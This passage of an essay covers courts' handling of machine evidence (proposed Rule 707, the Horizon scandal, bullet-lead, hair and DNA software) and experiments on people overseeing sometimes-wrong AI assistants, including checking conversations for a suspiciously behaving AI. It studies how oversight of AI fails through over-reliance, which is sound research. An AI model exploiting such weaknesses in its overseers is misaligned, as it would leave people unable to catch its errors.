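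Roth therefore proposes replacing cross-examination with safeguards suited to machines. The opposing side could get access to the program before trial, run it on inputs of their choosing, see how it has answered in similar cases, and sometimes inspect its source code. Courts could require validation for the particular use, warn jurors against trusting a machine too readily, or require corroboration before a conviction. The aim is to let the opposing side look for errors that the judge and jury would not find on their own.

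A murder case in New York shows how useful it can be to compare programs. Analysts gave DNA data from under the victim's fingernails to two competing programs. One returned an inconclusive result, and the other linked the sample to the accused, Oral Hillary. In 2016 the judge excluded the second result because the laboratory that had produced the data had never validated that program on its own work, a reason that did not depend on which program's mathematics was better.

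Developers may resist giving the defence access by claiming trade secrets, and access helps little if the defence cannot pay for an expert. Without ground truth, a tester may also find that two answers differ without knowing which is wrong.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 already applies to an AI system when an expert witness relies on it. The difficulty arises when a party offers the output without an expert. Furman, the federal judge who chairs the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by someone who merely "pressed the button". Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces the law professor Jeffrey Bellin's point that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

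In August 2025 the committee published a two-sentence proposed rule for comment. It would apply when a party offered machine-generated evidence without an expert and Rule 702 would have covered the same evidence if it came from a witness. The judge could then admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The proposal exempted "the output of simple scientific instruments", and the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, said it would not cover electric scales or blood-pressure machines. According to the law firm Proskauer, the vote to publish was 8–1, with the Justice Department against.

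The agenda for the May 2026 meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Some critics thought the problem was imaginary. A statement in the January hearing packet published by U.S. Courts (2026) said that parties were unlikely to offer AI output without an expert because doing so would be risky for them. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already doing this, especially in criminal cases.

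Other objections concerned the wording. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* reports that the American Bar Association found the rule redundant, while a trial lawyers' group feared that "machine-generated" would cover GPS data, surveillance footage and electronic health records. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) supports the rule's aim but argues that the text would let in more unreliable testimony rather than less.

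Critics also called the exemption for simple instruments vague, with some reason. People can trust a scale without an expert mainly because anyone can test it with a known weight. A facial recognition program may be just as simple to operate, but a juror has no comparably easy way to test it.

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. It drafted a new version that covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence and drops the exemption. The party offering the evidence would have to give notice and, usually, provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

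Under a draft note, the judge should consider whether the training data represent the population in the case and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. The judge should also consider whether people can reproduce or audit the output, whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system, and whether the other side has access to it and enough information about how it works. An overseer could ask the supplier of a verifier model nearly all of these questions.

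The note is less definite about systems whose results nobody can explain. In most cases, the judge should find that such a system has not been shown to be reliable. But the party offering the evidence can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system learned and by producing studies that show a low error rate. In practice, this could bring the courts close to Ortmann's view that good testing can stand in for an explanation. Much would then depend on whether the tests resemble the case, and the judge may again face two experts who disagree about that.

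The committee admits that it cannot fully replace cross-examination. Opponents could offer contrary studies or, in an approach similar to Roth's, show that the system has given inconsistent answers. The note also suggests telling jurors not to assume that a result is reliable just because a machine produced it. Bellin would instead use hearsay law to address the lack of cross-examination, but the committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

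A separate draft, Rule 901(c), covers deepfakes, which are recordings or images fabricated with AI. A party alleging a deepfake would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The committee is holding this draft in reserve because few courts have faced the problem. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). If courts do lack a reliable way to spot deepfakes, as OpenAI warns they may, the first requirement could be hard to meet even when the recording is fake, and a low number of challenges would be poor evidence that fakes are rare.

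The committee scheduled both drafts for discussion with technical experts and lawyers at its autumn meeting. PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules* lists the meeting for 15 October 2026 in Boston. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, from Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), describes the discussion's purpose as deciding whether the rules are necessary at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

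The revised Rule 707 would need another round of public comment and could not take effect before December 2029. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) suggests that the delay may show whether the problem is big enough to need a rule. Meanwhile, a party who offers AI output through a technician may have to meet only the modest standard for authentication, unless the judge requires more.

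## Machine and forensic evidence that courts accepted and later found unreliable

The American standard, though modest, requires someone to show that a machine's output is accurate. Courts in England and Wales have instead presumed since 2000 that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Since then, they have convicted hundreds of people who ran local post offices of theft, fraud or false accounting, often over money that may never have been missing.

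### Horizon and the missing money

In 2000 the Post Office began installing Horizon, a till and accounting system from the computer company Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who run branches under contract, had to use it. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office treated the difference as a real loss and told the subpostmaster to repay it. Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, and a branch could not begin a new accounting period until the subpostmaster had declared the previous one complete. Some subpostmasters paid out of their savings. Others entered false cash figures to stay open, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

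A subpostmaster could count the cash but could not check the figure it was supposed to match. The branch's transaction logs were available for only 42 days at first, and they did not show what had happened in the central computers. Fujitsu held a record of every keystroke, along with logs of known errors, and the Post Office had a contractual right to see all of it.

An earlier law might have helped. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reprints, barred a statement produced by a computer unless someone showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the statement. In practice this test was easy to meet. In 1993 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working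 properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament repealed the section in 1999. Courts now presume that a computer was working properly, and the prosecution has to prove it only if the defendant first points to evidence of a fault.

That is reasonable for a device whose faults are plain to anyone who uses it. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, criticises the Law Commission for reasoning from basic breath-alcohol devices. Subpostmasters could not examine the systems in which Horizon's faults lay, so they had little chance of getting the evidence they needed to show a fault. According to Computer Weekly, the Post Office had supported the change in the law.

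Keeping section 69 might not have saved them, though. Fujitsu employees gave the prosecution statements that Horizon was sound, and one of them could presumably have signed whatever certificate a court required.

### How the error records stayed out of court

In 2006 the Post Office took Lee Castleton to court for refusing to pay a shortfall of £25,859. Castleton, who had no lawyer, asked for details of the problems other branches were reporting. Subpostmasters were making 12,000 to 15,000 calls a month about technical problems with Horizon, but the Post Office did not disclose this. Its solicitor later defended the decision by calling the request onerous. Castleton lost, faced £321,000 in legal costs and went bankrupt.

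In *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the Court of Appeal reviewed 42 convictions and knew of none in which the defence had received Fujitsu's error logs. One of the 42 defendants, Josephine Hamilton, had called the Horizon helpdesk 26 times. The Post Office's own investigator reported no evidence that she had stolen anything. Prosecutors still would not drop the theft charge unless she repaid £36,644.89, and they refused any plea that blamed the computer. She pleaded guilty to false accounting. An internal note in the case of Hughie Thomas, who went to prison, recorded that the Post Office would accept a plea "providing the Defendant accepts that the Horizon system was working perfectly".

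In 2010 a Post Office manager, Rod Ismay, wrote an internal report that cited the record of prosecutions as support for the view that subpostmasters were guilty and Horizon was not faulty. He considered an independent review but decided against it. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any investigation in court, and that any sign of doubt would mean halting every prosecution. But accusations based on Horizon's data had produced the guilty pleas that made Horizon look accurate, a circularity also found in polygraph studies that rely on confessions.

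### The 2019 judgment

In 2003, Jason Coyne, an expert appointed by both sides in a civil dispute over a Lancashire branch, reported that Horizon could have caused the discrepancies. The Post Office dropped its claim and settled. Computer Weekly reported on Horizon's problems in 2009, and Second Sight, the accountants the Post Office hired in 2012, found that the system could be flawed from a user's point of view. But no court saw the error logs until 555 subpostmasters had sued the Post Office together.

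In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the High Court judge Fraser (2019) found that Horizon's first version was "not remotely robust". The evidence established 25 bugs that could affect branch accounts, 22 of which had left lasting errors. Even the Post Office's expert accepted that there was strong evidence that at least 12 had done so. In 2010, while one of the bugs was affecting about 40 branches, Fujitsu and Post Office staff discussed a note on how to deal with it. The note warned that news of the bug might give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon" for later discrepancies.

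Fraser also found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and that these would look like the subpostmaster's own. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee, had described this access, and other witnesses from Fujitsu conceded it only shortly before they testified. Fujitsu kept no logs of such access before 2009, and from then until July 2015 it recorded only when someone signed on and off. In September 2019, months after the trial ended, Fujitsu produced about 5,000 more entries from its error logs.

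The judgment did not decide what had caused any particular shortfall. Fraser accepted that the version of Horizon in use since 2017 was relatively robust, but pointed out that this could not show earlier versions had been, because developers had improved the system partly by fixing bugs found while it was in use.

In 2021 the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof. It quashed 39 of the 42 convictions because a fair trial had been impossible and the prosecutions were an affront to public conscience, as Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024) explains. Parliament quashed most of the remaining Horizon convictions by statute in May 2024. That Act cleared 611 people, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (2026). The courts had already quashed the only relevant convictions of another 101 people,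 according to the Ministry of Justice's *Quashed convictions management information* (2025). The Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation* reports a further 64 quashed convictions in Scotland. Many more people lost money or their branches without being convicted. By March 2026 over 12,000 claimants had received about £1,519 million, according to the UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 March 2026* (2026).

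The 2024 Act cleared people by category, based on conditions such as the date and type of offence and whether the branch had Horizon. The totals therefore do not show how many shortfalls the software caused, and they may include some people who did take money. After so many years, with some of the audit data gone, nobody can reliably tell who did. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reported that convictions linked to Capture, another Post Office system, were still in dispute in June 2026.

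### Where reform of the presumption stands

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It proposed that any reform cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. It classed text messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts as captured or recorded evidence.

Respondents disagreed more about what should replace the presumption than about whether it had failed. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argued that rebutting the presumption had become unreasonably difficult. In *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, the academics Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) regarded both the presumption and the old section 69 as outdated. Garrod (2025), on behalf of legal executives, welcomed reform in *Use of evidence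 generated by software* but asked that it not overburden people who submit software evidence.

Dillon's *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal* reports the ministry's caution that changing the presumption would not cure deliberate failures to disclose evidence. The objection is fair, since the Post Office already had a legal duty to hand over material that might help the defence. Requiring the prosecution to prove reliability would still have changed the outcome in some cases, because withholding the error logs would then have weakened the prosecution's own case.

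The call for evidence closed on 15 April 2025, and the government that issued it left office in 2026. On its page, the ministry still promises a summary of the responses "in due course" and announces no change to the presumption.

### Bullet lead: good chemistry and a bad inference

Horizon's figures were sometimes wrong. In the FBI's bullet-lead cases the figures were right, and the trouble lay in what examiners said they meant.

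From the 1960s, the FBI Laboratory compared the lead in bullets when investigators had no gun or a bullet was too damaged to match to one. Chemists measured traces of elements such as antimony, arsenic and copper in a fragment from the crime scene and in cartridges from the suspect's home. If the amounts were indistinguishable, examiners testified that the bullets probably came from the same source. Some told juries that the bullets came from the same box.

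Nobody had established how many other bullets would also match. In 2004 the National Research Council reported that a single uniform batch of lead could make from 12,000 to 35 million small-calibre bullets. Separate batches could also have the same composition, and one box could contain bullets from several batches. A match was therefore some evidence of a connection, but examiners had no sound way to tell a jury how strong that evidence was.

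Judges had relied on the accuracy of the instruments, the FBI's reputation and earlier decisions to admit the same evidence. None of these showed whether bullets with matching lead came from the same box. William Tobin, a retired FBI metallurgist, investigated the question independently and published a critical study with Erik Randich and others in 2002. The FBI then commissioned a review by the National Research Council. In 2005, the FBI stopped using bullet lead analysis after about four decades.

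The FBI estimated that it had examined bullet lead in about 2,500 cases since the early 1980s, and that prosecutors had used the results at trial in fewer than a fifth of them. The number of wrongful convictions is unknown. The bureau told police and prosecutors about its decision but agreed to look for affected trials only after *The Washington Post* and the television programme *60 Minutes* investigated in 2007.

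### Hair comparison

FBI examiners compared hairs side by side under a microscope, looking at features such as colour, thickness and the distribution of pigment. This can rule people out, since a straight blond hair did not come from someone with tightly curled black hair. If the examiner saw no difference, the suspect was one of a group of people with similar hair, and nobody had measured how large such groups were. Many examiners testified as if a match came close to identifying someone.

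In 1980 a Washington jury convicted Santae Tribble of killing a taxi driver. An FBI examiner had linked Tribble to a hair from a stocking mask, and the prosecutor suggested there was a one-in-ten-million chance that it belonged to someone else. Neither the jurors nor the examiner could check this. In 2012, after Tribble had spent 28 years in custody, DNA tests showed that one of the 13 hairs from the mask came from a dog and that none was Tribble's.

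Public defenders in Washington obtained DNA tests that cleared Tribble and two other men convicted partly on FBI hair evidence. The FBI and the Justice Department then agreed to review old testimony with the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. Their first results, in April 2015, covered 268 trials in which hair testimony had counted against the defendant. Examiners had made scientifically invalid statements in 257 of these trials, or 96%. Of the 28 examiners, 26 had made such statements in testimony or reports. At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death, and nine of them had already been executed. The review found errors in 33 of the death penalty cases.

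The reviewers judged the testimony and not the defendants' guilt, so 257 is the number of trials with overstated testimony. They looked for three errors: attributing a hair to one person, giving a probability without supporting data, and citing the examiner's years of experience as if they were an error rate.

In 2002 Max Houck and Bruce Budowle, then both at the FBI, checked microscopic hair comparisons against tests of mitochondrial DNA, the small portion of DNA that a child inherits only from its mother. Examiners had matched 80 hairs to a particular person, and DNA ruled that person out for nine of them, or 11%. This is the share of matches that were wrong, and the false-positive rate can't be calculated from it alone.

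### Breath-alcohol machines

Police breath machines shine infrared light through a breath sample, measure how much of the light the alcohol absorbs, and convert the result into an estimate of blood alcohol. The driver usually has no second sample to test. Defence lawyers have therefore challenged the machine itself, and in New Jersey and Massachusetts they began with its source code.

The German company Dräger at first resisted showing defendants in New Jersey the code of its breath-testing machine, the Alcotest 7110. Experts for both sides eventually examined it, and those for the defence reported thousands of departures from good programming practice. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the state's Supreme Court found one fault that could produce a wrong reading, a memory error that could occur when a driver gave a third breath sample. The court ordered a correction and otherwise accepted the machine,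 on conditions that included careful calibration.

Calibration mattered far more than the code. Technicians test the machine with vapour from a solution containing a known amount of alcohol. A warmer solution gives off more alcohol, so they first have to check its temperature with a thermometer traceable to national standards. In 2016 prosecutors charged a State Police sergeant with skipping that step and certifying that he had done it. Two years later, in *State v. Cassidy*, the court excluded results from the machines the sergeant had calibrated because the state could no longer show that they were accurate. The ruling affected 20,667 people, though the court did not find that the readings were wrong.

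Massachusetts used a newer Dräger model, and defence experts studied its code as well. In 2017 Judge Robert Brennan accepted the machine's design and software but excluded results from before September 2014, because the state office that calibrated the machines had lacked a written protocol. Later that year defence lawyers discovered that the office had withheld more than 400 records of failed calibrations, and the state dismissed the office's head. In *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023) the state's highest court barred results from June 2011 to April 2019. About 27,000 people had pleaded guilty or been convicted in cases that relied on those results.

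Two long disputes over source code had uncovered one bug that mattered, while paperwork that any lawyer could read undermined the results of nearly 48,000 people. In the Horizon case, the software itself was at fault, but there too the revealing documents were logs of past failures. These cases also raise doubts about the British proposal to leave breathalyser readouts out of reform, because a breath machine calculates its reading, and the accuracy of that calculation depends on the machine's last calibration.

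### What a likelihood ratio says

When several people have touched a gun or a mask, a laboratory may recover a mixture of their DNA, sometimes from only a few cells each. At each DNA location the laboratory tests, a person has one or two of many possible variants. The mixture shows everyone's variants, except some that are missing because there was too little DNA, along with false ones created by the copying process. Probabilistic genotyping software estimates how well a suspect's DNA would explain the result.

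They report a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under two explanations:

P(evidence | the suspect contributed) / P(evidence | the suspect did not contribute)

The figure of 18 calculated earlier for a verifier model's flag was a ratio of this kind. Suppose a clear, single-person stain shows a DNA pattern that the suspect shares with one person in 1,000. A match was certain if the suspect left the stain and had a 1 in 1,000 chance if a random stranger did, so the ratio is 1,000. The odds that the suspect left the stain also depend on how many other people could have left it. If 100,000 others could have, about 100 of them share the pattern, and with no other evidence the suspect is one of roughly 101 candidates. The odds are then about 100 to 1 against the suspect having left it, rather than 1,000 to 1 in favor.

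For a DNA mixture, the likelihood ratio depends on modelling choices, such as how many people contributed and how often small amounts of DNA go undetected. No laboratory can look up the true ratio, just as Regnault could not look up the true temperature. Two programs can therefore disagree even if neither has a coding mistake.

A laboratory can still test such a program without opening it. If the ratios are sound, their average over people who did not contribute cannot exceed 1, because the denominators cancel:

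Σ P(E | did not) × [P(E | did) / P(E | did not)] = Σ P(E | did) ≤ 1

Here *E* runs over every result that a non-contributor could produce, so no more than one non-contributor in *x* should receive a ratio of *x* or higher. A tester can mix DNA from known people and compare the mixture with 100,000 profiles of people who were not in it. About 100 at most should receive a ratio of 1,000 or more, and a program that gives such ratios to 2,000 of them is overstating its evidence. However, there are too few profiles to test the highest ratios this way. Prosecutors often present ratios in the millions or billions, which would take millions or billions of comparisons to confirm.

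### Two programs and one set of fingernails

Two programs gave different answers in the Oral Hillary case, which concerned the 2011 killing of 12-year-old Garrett Phillips in Potsdam, New York. TrueAllele, from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, returned an inconclusive result. STRmix, developed by government scientists in New Zealand and Australia, gave a result that linked Hillary to the sample. Prosecutors tried Hillary without the STRmix result, and the judge acquitted him in September 2016.

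A jury that had heard only the STRmix result would not have known how much it depended on the choice of program. STRmix could still have been right despite the disagreement, because a more sensitive program may extract information that another cannot. But nobody could tell whether STRmix had done so without a validation study on similar mixtures handled by the same laboratory.

### The case for secrecy and the case against it

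Cybergenetics treats TrueAllele's source code as a trade secret. Its founder, Mark Perlin, argues that competitors could copy the code. He also argues that reading it would be a poor way to learn whether the program works, and that the direct way is to test the program on mixtures of known composition. The company points to dozens of validation studies, several peer-reviewed, and offers to let defendants run the program on their own data.

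The makers can also point out how badly people did without such programs. In 2013 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sent the same DNA data to 108 laboratories. In the hardest case, 74 of them wrongly included someone whose DNA was not in the mixture.

However, most of the validation studies came from the developers. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology asked for evaluation by independent groups. It considered the programs validated only for mixtures of up to three people in which the person in question had supplied at least a fifth of the DNA. Two years later, STRmix's developers responded with results on 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories. The study covered many more conditions, but the developers still led it.

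Tests may also miss a fault that arises only in unusual samples. In 2015 the authorities in Queensland confirmed that a coding error in STRmix had affected the figures in 60 cases. New York City's medical examiner had written another program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, and fought to keep its code private until a federal judge ordered access in 2016. Nathaniel Adams, an expert for the defence, found a function that dropped some data from the calculation without a warning to the user. The laboratory maintained that this made little difference to the results, but users and courts had been relying on validation of a program whose published description did not mention the function.

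In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court had to decide whether a defendant could see TrueAllele's code. Prosecutors had used the program to connect Corey Pickett to a gun and a ski mask after a fatal shooting in Jersey City. Cybergenetics, the program's developer, offered to let the defense inspect the code under its supervision, with only handwritten notes allowed and heavy financial penalties for a leak. The program had about 170,000 lines of code, so a review at ten lines an hour would have taken eight and a half years.

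The court held that Pickett's experts could examine the code and related development records under a protective order, so that the defence could challenge the program's reliability before the judge decided whether to admit its results. A defendant must show a specific need, and the order limits what the experts may disclose, which addresses much of the concern about competitors. The court reasoned that validation studies could not establish whether the code correctly implemented the method they described. Other courts have disagreed. New York's highest court, for example, accepted TrueAllele evidence in *People v. Wakefield* (2022), although the defence had not seen the source code.

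Each side is right about a different kind of error. Tests on known mixtures measure how often a program gives misleading results on samples like those in the test, whatever the cause. Reading the code can reveal a rule that will give wrong results on samples nobody thought to test. Neither method would have revealed the skipped thermometer step in New Jersey.

### How the errors lasted

Courts repeatedly treated earlier acceptance as a substitute for testing. Judges admitted hair and bullet-lead evidence partly because other judges had done so. Most of these decisions rested on the same untested claim, so repeating it added no evidence, just as extra followers who believe whatever Goldman's guru says add no evidence that he is right. The long line of decisions still looked like accumulated experience, and Horizon's run of convictions misled people in the same way.

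The organisations that vouched for a tool usually had a stake in it. Fujitsu ran Horizon and supplied witnesses to defend it, and the Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. FBI examiners testified about techniques that their own laboratory had promoted. A developer's validation study can still be useful, since developers often know best where a tool is likely to fail, but because of their stake in the tool, someone else also needs the raw results, including the failures.

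Subpostmasters, public defenders, a retired metallurgist and journalists, all outside the organisations that relied on the tools, exposed most of the errors. They succeeded once they had obtained something the court had not seen, such as an error log or a DNA test. Outsiders may find a slightly smaller share of errors than these cases suggest, because an organisation that quietly finds and fixes its own fault seldom becomes a famous case. These cases also don't show how often machine evidence is wrong, since nobody has re-examined a random sample of it.

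### Checks that worked

DNA testing exposed the errors in hair comparison because its results did not depend on an examiner's visual judgment. The FBI's handling of bullet lead analysis shows that an outside review can change an institution's practice even when the institution has a great deal to lose. The FBI asked for a review, received unfavorable findings and stopped using the technique the following year, although it was slow to help people already in prison. The Post Office, by contrast, turned down an outside review in 2010 because it would have had to disclose the result.

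Routine tests can find problems sooner if analysts do not know they are being tested. Most forensic laboratories test their analysts every year, but the analysts recognise the test samples and can take extra care with them. In 2015 the Houston Forensic Science Center began planting made-up cases in its ordinary workload. Its quality staff prepare evidence for which they know the right answer and submit it as if it came from the police. Of 973 blind samples submitted by the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests.

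Like LIGO's planted signals, these samples test the whole process, including the paperwork, the instrument and the person who reads it. A blind sample sent through the Massachusetts breath-testing office could have revealed a badly calibrated machine even if no one had kept the failed worksheets. The samples have to resemble real evidence, which is easier with a bag of powder or a vial of blood than with a mixture of four people's DNA from a gun grip.

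## Experiments on people who judge with an AI assistant that is sometimes wrong

Experimenters test people who judge with AI help much as the Houston laboratory tested its analysts. They collect cases with known answers, give some people an AI assistant that is sometimes wrong, and compare them with people who work alone.

Average accuracy can hide an assistant's effect. Suppose people get 70 of 100 cases right alone and 70 right with the assistant. The assistant may have changed nothing, or it may have corrected ten mistakes and caused ten others. The more informative studies therefore report people's accuracy separately for the cases the assistant got right and those it got wrong.

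Over-reliance means accepting the assistant's verdict when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Cases that the assistant gets wrong are often hard for people too, so people would get some of them wrong even without the assistant. The usual sign of over-reliance is that people do worse on these cases with the assistant than without it.

### Verdicts and evidence in a fact-checking task

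Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot, Gemini, had written for real users. Three trained fact-checkers had already judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the ground truth. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, also built an AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, copies out the most relevant passages, explains what they imply about each claim, and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence, taking the most common verdict as its answer and the share of usable runs that gave this verdict as its confidence.

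The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 people who checked them without help were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% of the time by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the majority vote was right more often than the AI, 71.3% of the time compared with 60.5%. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's answers for the rest was right 89.3% of the time, or on about 30 more sentences than the AI alone. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gain might well be smaller on new sentences.

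They then tested whether the AI could help people with those 280 sentences, even though people were more accurate on them than it was. Nine groups saw different parts of the AI's output and a tenth saw none, with about 70 people in each. The results for three of the groups were:

| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
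| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. People who saw only the evidence did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Showing only the evidence was the one display that clearly raised overall accuracy.

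People seem to have found a verdict harder to reject when it came with support. Those who saw only a verdict did slightly worse on sentences where it was wrong, but the drop was not statistically significant. It became significant when the display added a confidence score, even though the scores for all these sentences were low. The drop was largest when the display added evidence and reasoning.

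People saw warnings in several places on the display that the AI's output might be misleading. Jain's team also offered some people a bonus worth an hour's pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. The bonus made people who worked without the AI's help more accurate on the sentences that the AI got wrong, but it did not reduce over-reliance among those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts.

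The evidence may have been harmless partly because much of it was sound. If the AI finds the right passage but draws the wrong conclusion from it, a careful reader can still reach the right answer. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the final verdict was right and did not score the quotations separately. Evidence alone might do more harm if the AI picked misleading passages.

In a further experiment, 264 people checked the doubtful sentences with access to the evidence. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and combining their answers with the AI's raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. People from the earlier experiments could take part, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

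By the third round of experiments, practice had raised the accuracy of people from the same pool who worked alone from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Evidence no longer helped people in this pool on the 280 doubtful sentences. The display with the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence now lowered their accuracy overall, probably because they had less to gain from the AI where it was right. An organisation that tests a display on new reviewers should therefore test it again after they have done the job for a while.

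### Harder questions and a newer model

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried to extend these results to a wider range of questions. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and detecting deception. More than 420 people without relevant expertise answered them, as did OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

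The analysis covered 952 questions, after excluding one source on which the model made almost no mistakes and some questions used to tune the method. The model was right on 68.9% of these and the people's majority vote on 49.9%. Sending the questions the model was unsure about to people raised accuracy to only 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. People could improve on the model's answer on only the 8.9% of questions where it was wrong and they were right, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were. On the questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

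People could help detect deception. On one set of conversations, they did about as well as the model, but they tended to catch attempts to manipulate someone, while the model tended to catch technical threats. An overseer who could tell which conversations to send to people would benefit from this difference, but the model's confidence did not indicate which ones to send.

Xu and colleagues also tested ways of helping people with the questions on which the model was least confident. In one test, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy on 122 such questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions where the model's own answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily have been due to chance.

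Xu's team interprets this pattern as over-reliance. That may be right, since people tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. But people did no worse on the model's errors than they had alone, so the figures show that the suggestions gave little help there, not that they did harm. The figures also don't show that people evaluated the suggestions well. Someone who copied the model's first answer every time would have scored 37.7%, almost the same as people who considered both suggestions.

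In another test, the model broke each question into smaller ones and gave people the ones it had low confidence in. This seemed to help with long documents and hurt with graduate-level science, though each result rests on few questions. It did not help with detecting deception. For example, when a conversation included gardening advice, the model produced questions about gardening but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so nobody considered what an overseer would most want to know. An overseer who uses a tool to divide up a question needs to check that the parts still include the original question.

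### Whether talking to a model exposes its mistakes

The people in these two studies could not question the AI, but in experiments that Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022, people questioned an unreliable model in a chat. They got more answers right than the model alone or people without it, and the researchers suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reexamine the data and suggest a simpler explanation for part of the result. On questions of factual knowledge, people were less likely to be right after more than one round of messages with the model. They may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's when they did not.

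Suppose a person answers 100 questions with two options each. They know the answer to 40 and would get half of the other 60 right by guessing, so they would score 70 alone. The model is right on 75% of each group. If the person uses this strategy, answering the 40 themselves and copying the model on the other 60, they get 40 + 45 = 85 right. That is more than the person's 70 or the model's 75, even though the person hasn't assessed any arguments.

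This strategy stops helping when the model correctly answers every question the person knows the answer to. If the model is right on all 40 of those questions and 35 of the rest, it still scores 75, but the pair now scores 75 too. The person no longer improves the score, even though the model is no more accurate overall.

The reanalysis does not prove that people used this strategy. They may have talked longer about questions they found hard, which would also link long conversations to wrong answers. The reanalysis also does not explain why people working with the model did well on the other task, which involved reading long texts.

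Recchia and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on questions that few participants could answer for themselves. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, and the model's direct answer was right on exactly three. Participants read that the model was usually but not always right, and received suggestions for cross-examining it. They were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting its direct answers.

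In 72 cases, people reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from what it told them, or both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. Looking for contradictions would not work against a model that was consistently wrong or could lie without contradicting itself.

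A second experiment removed several possible excuses for poor performance. Recchia's team recruited 106 freelancers who had done well on a trial task and paid them $17.50 per question. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then had about 20 minutes to research the question online without using other AI systems. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

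The people with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. If everyone used the suggested 20 minutes, together they did about 1,700 hours of research. They would have been right at least as often if they had accepted GPT-4's answers without reading them. Experts who reviewed the lists thought that only about 40% of the suggestions would help a non-expert, so better lists might have improved the result.

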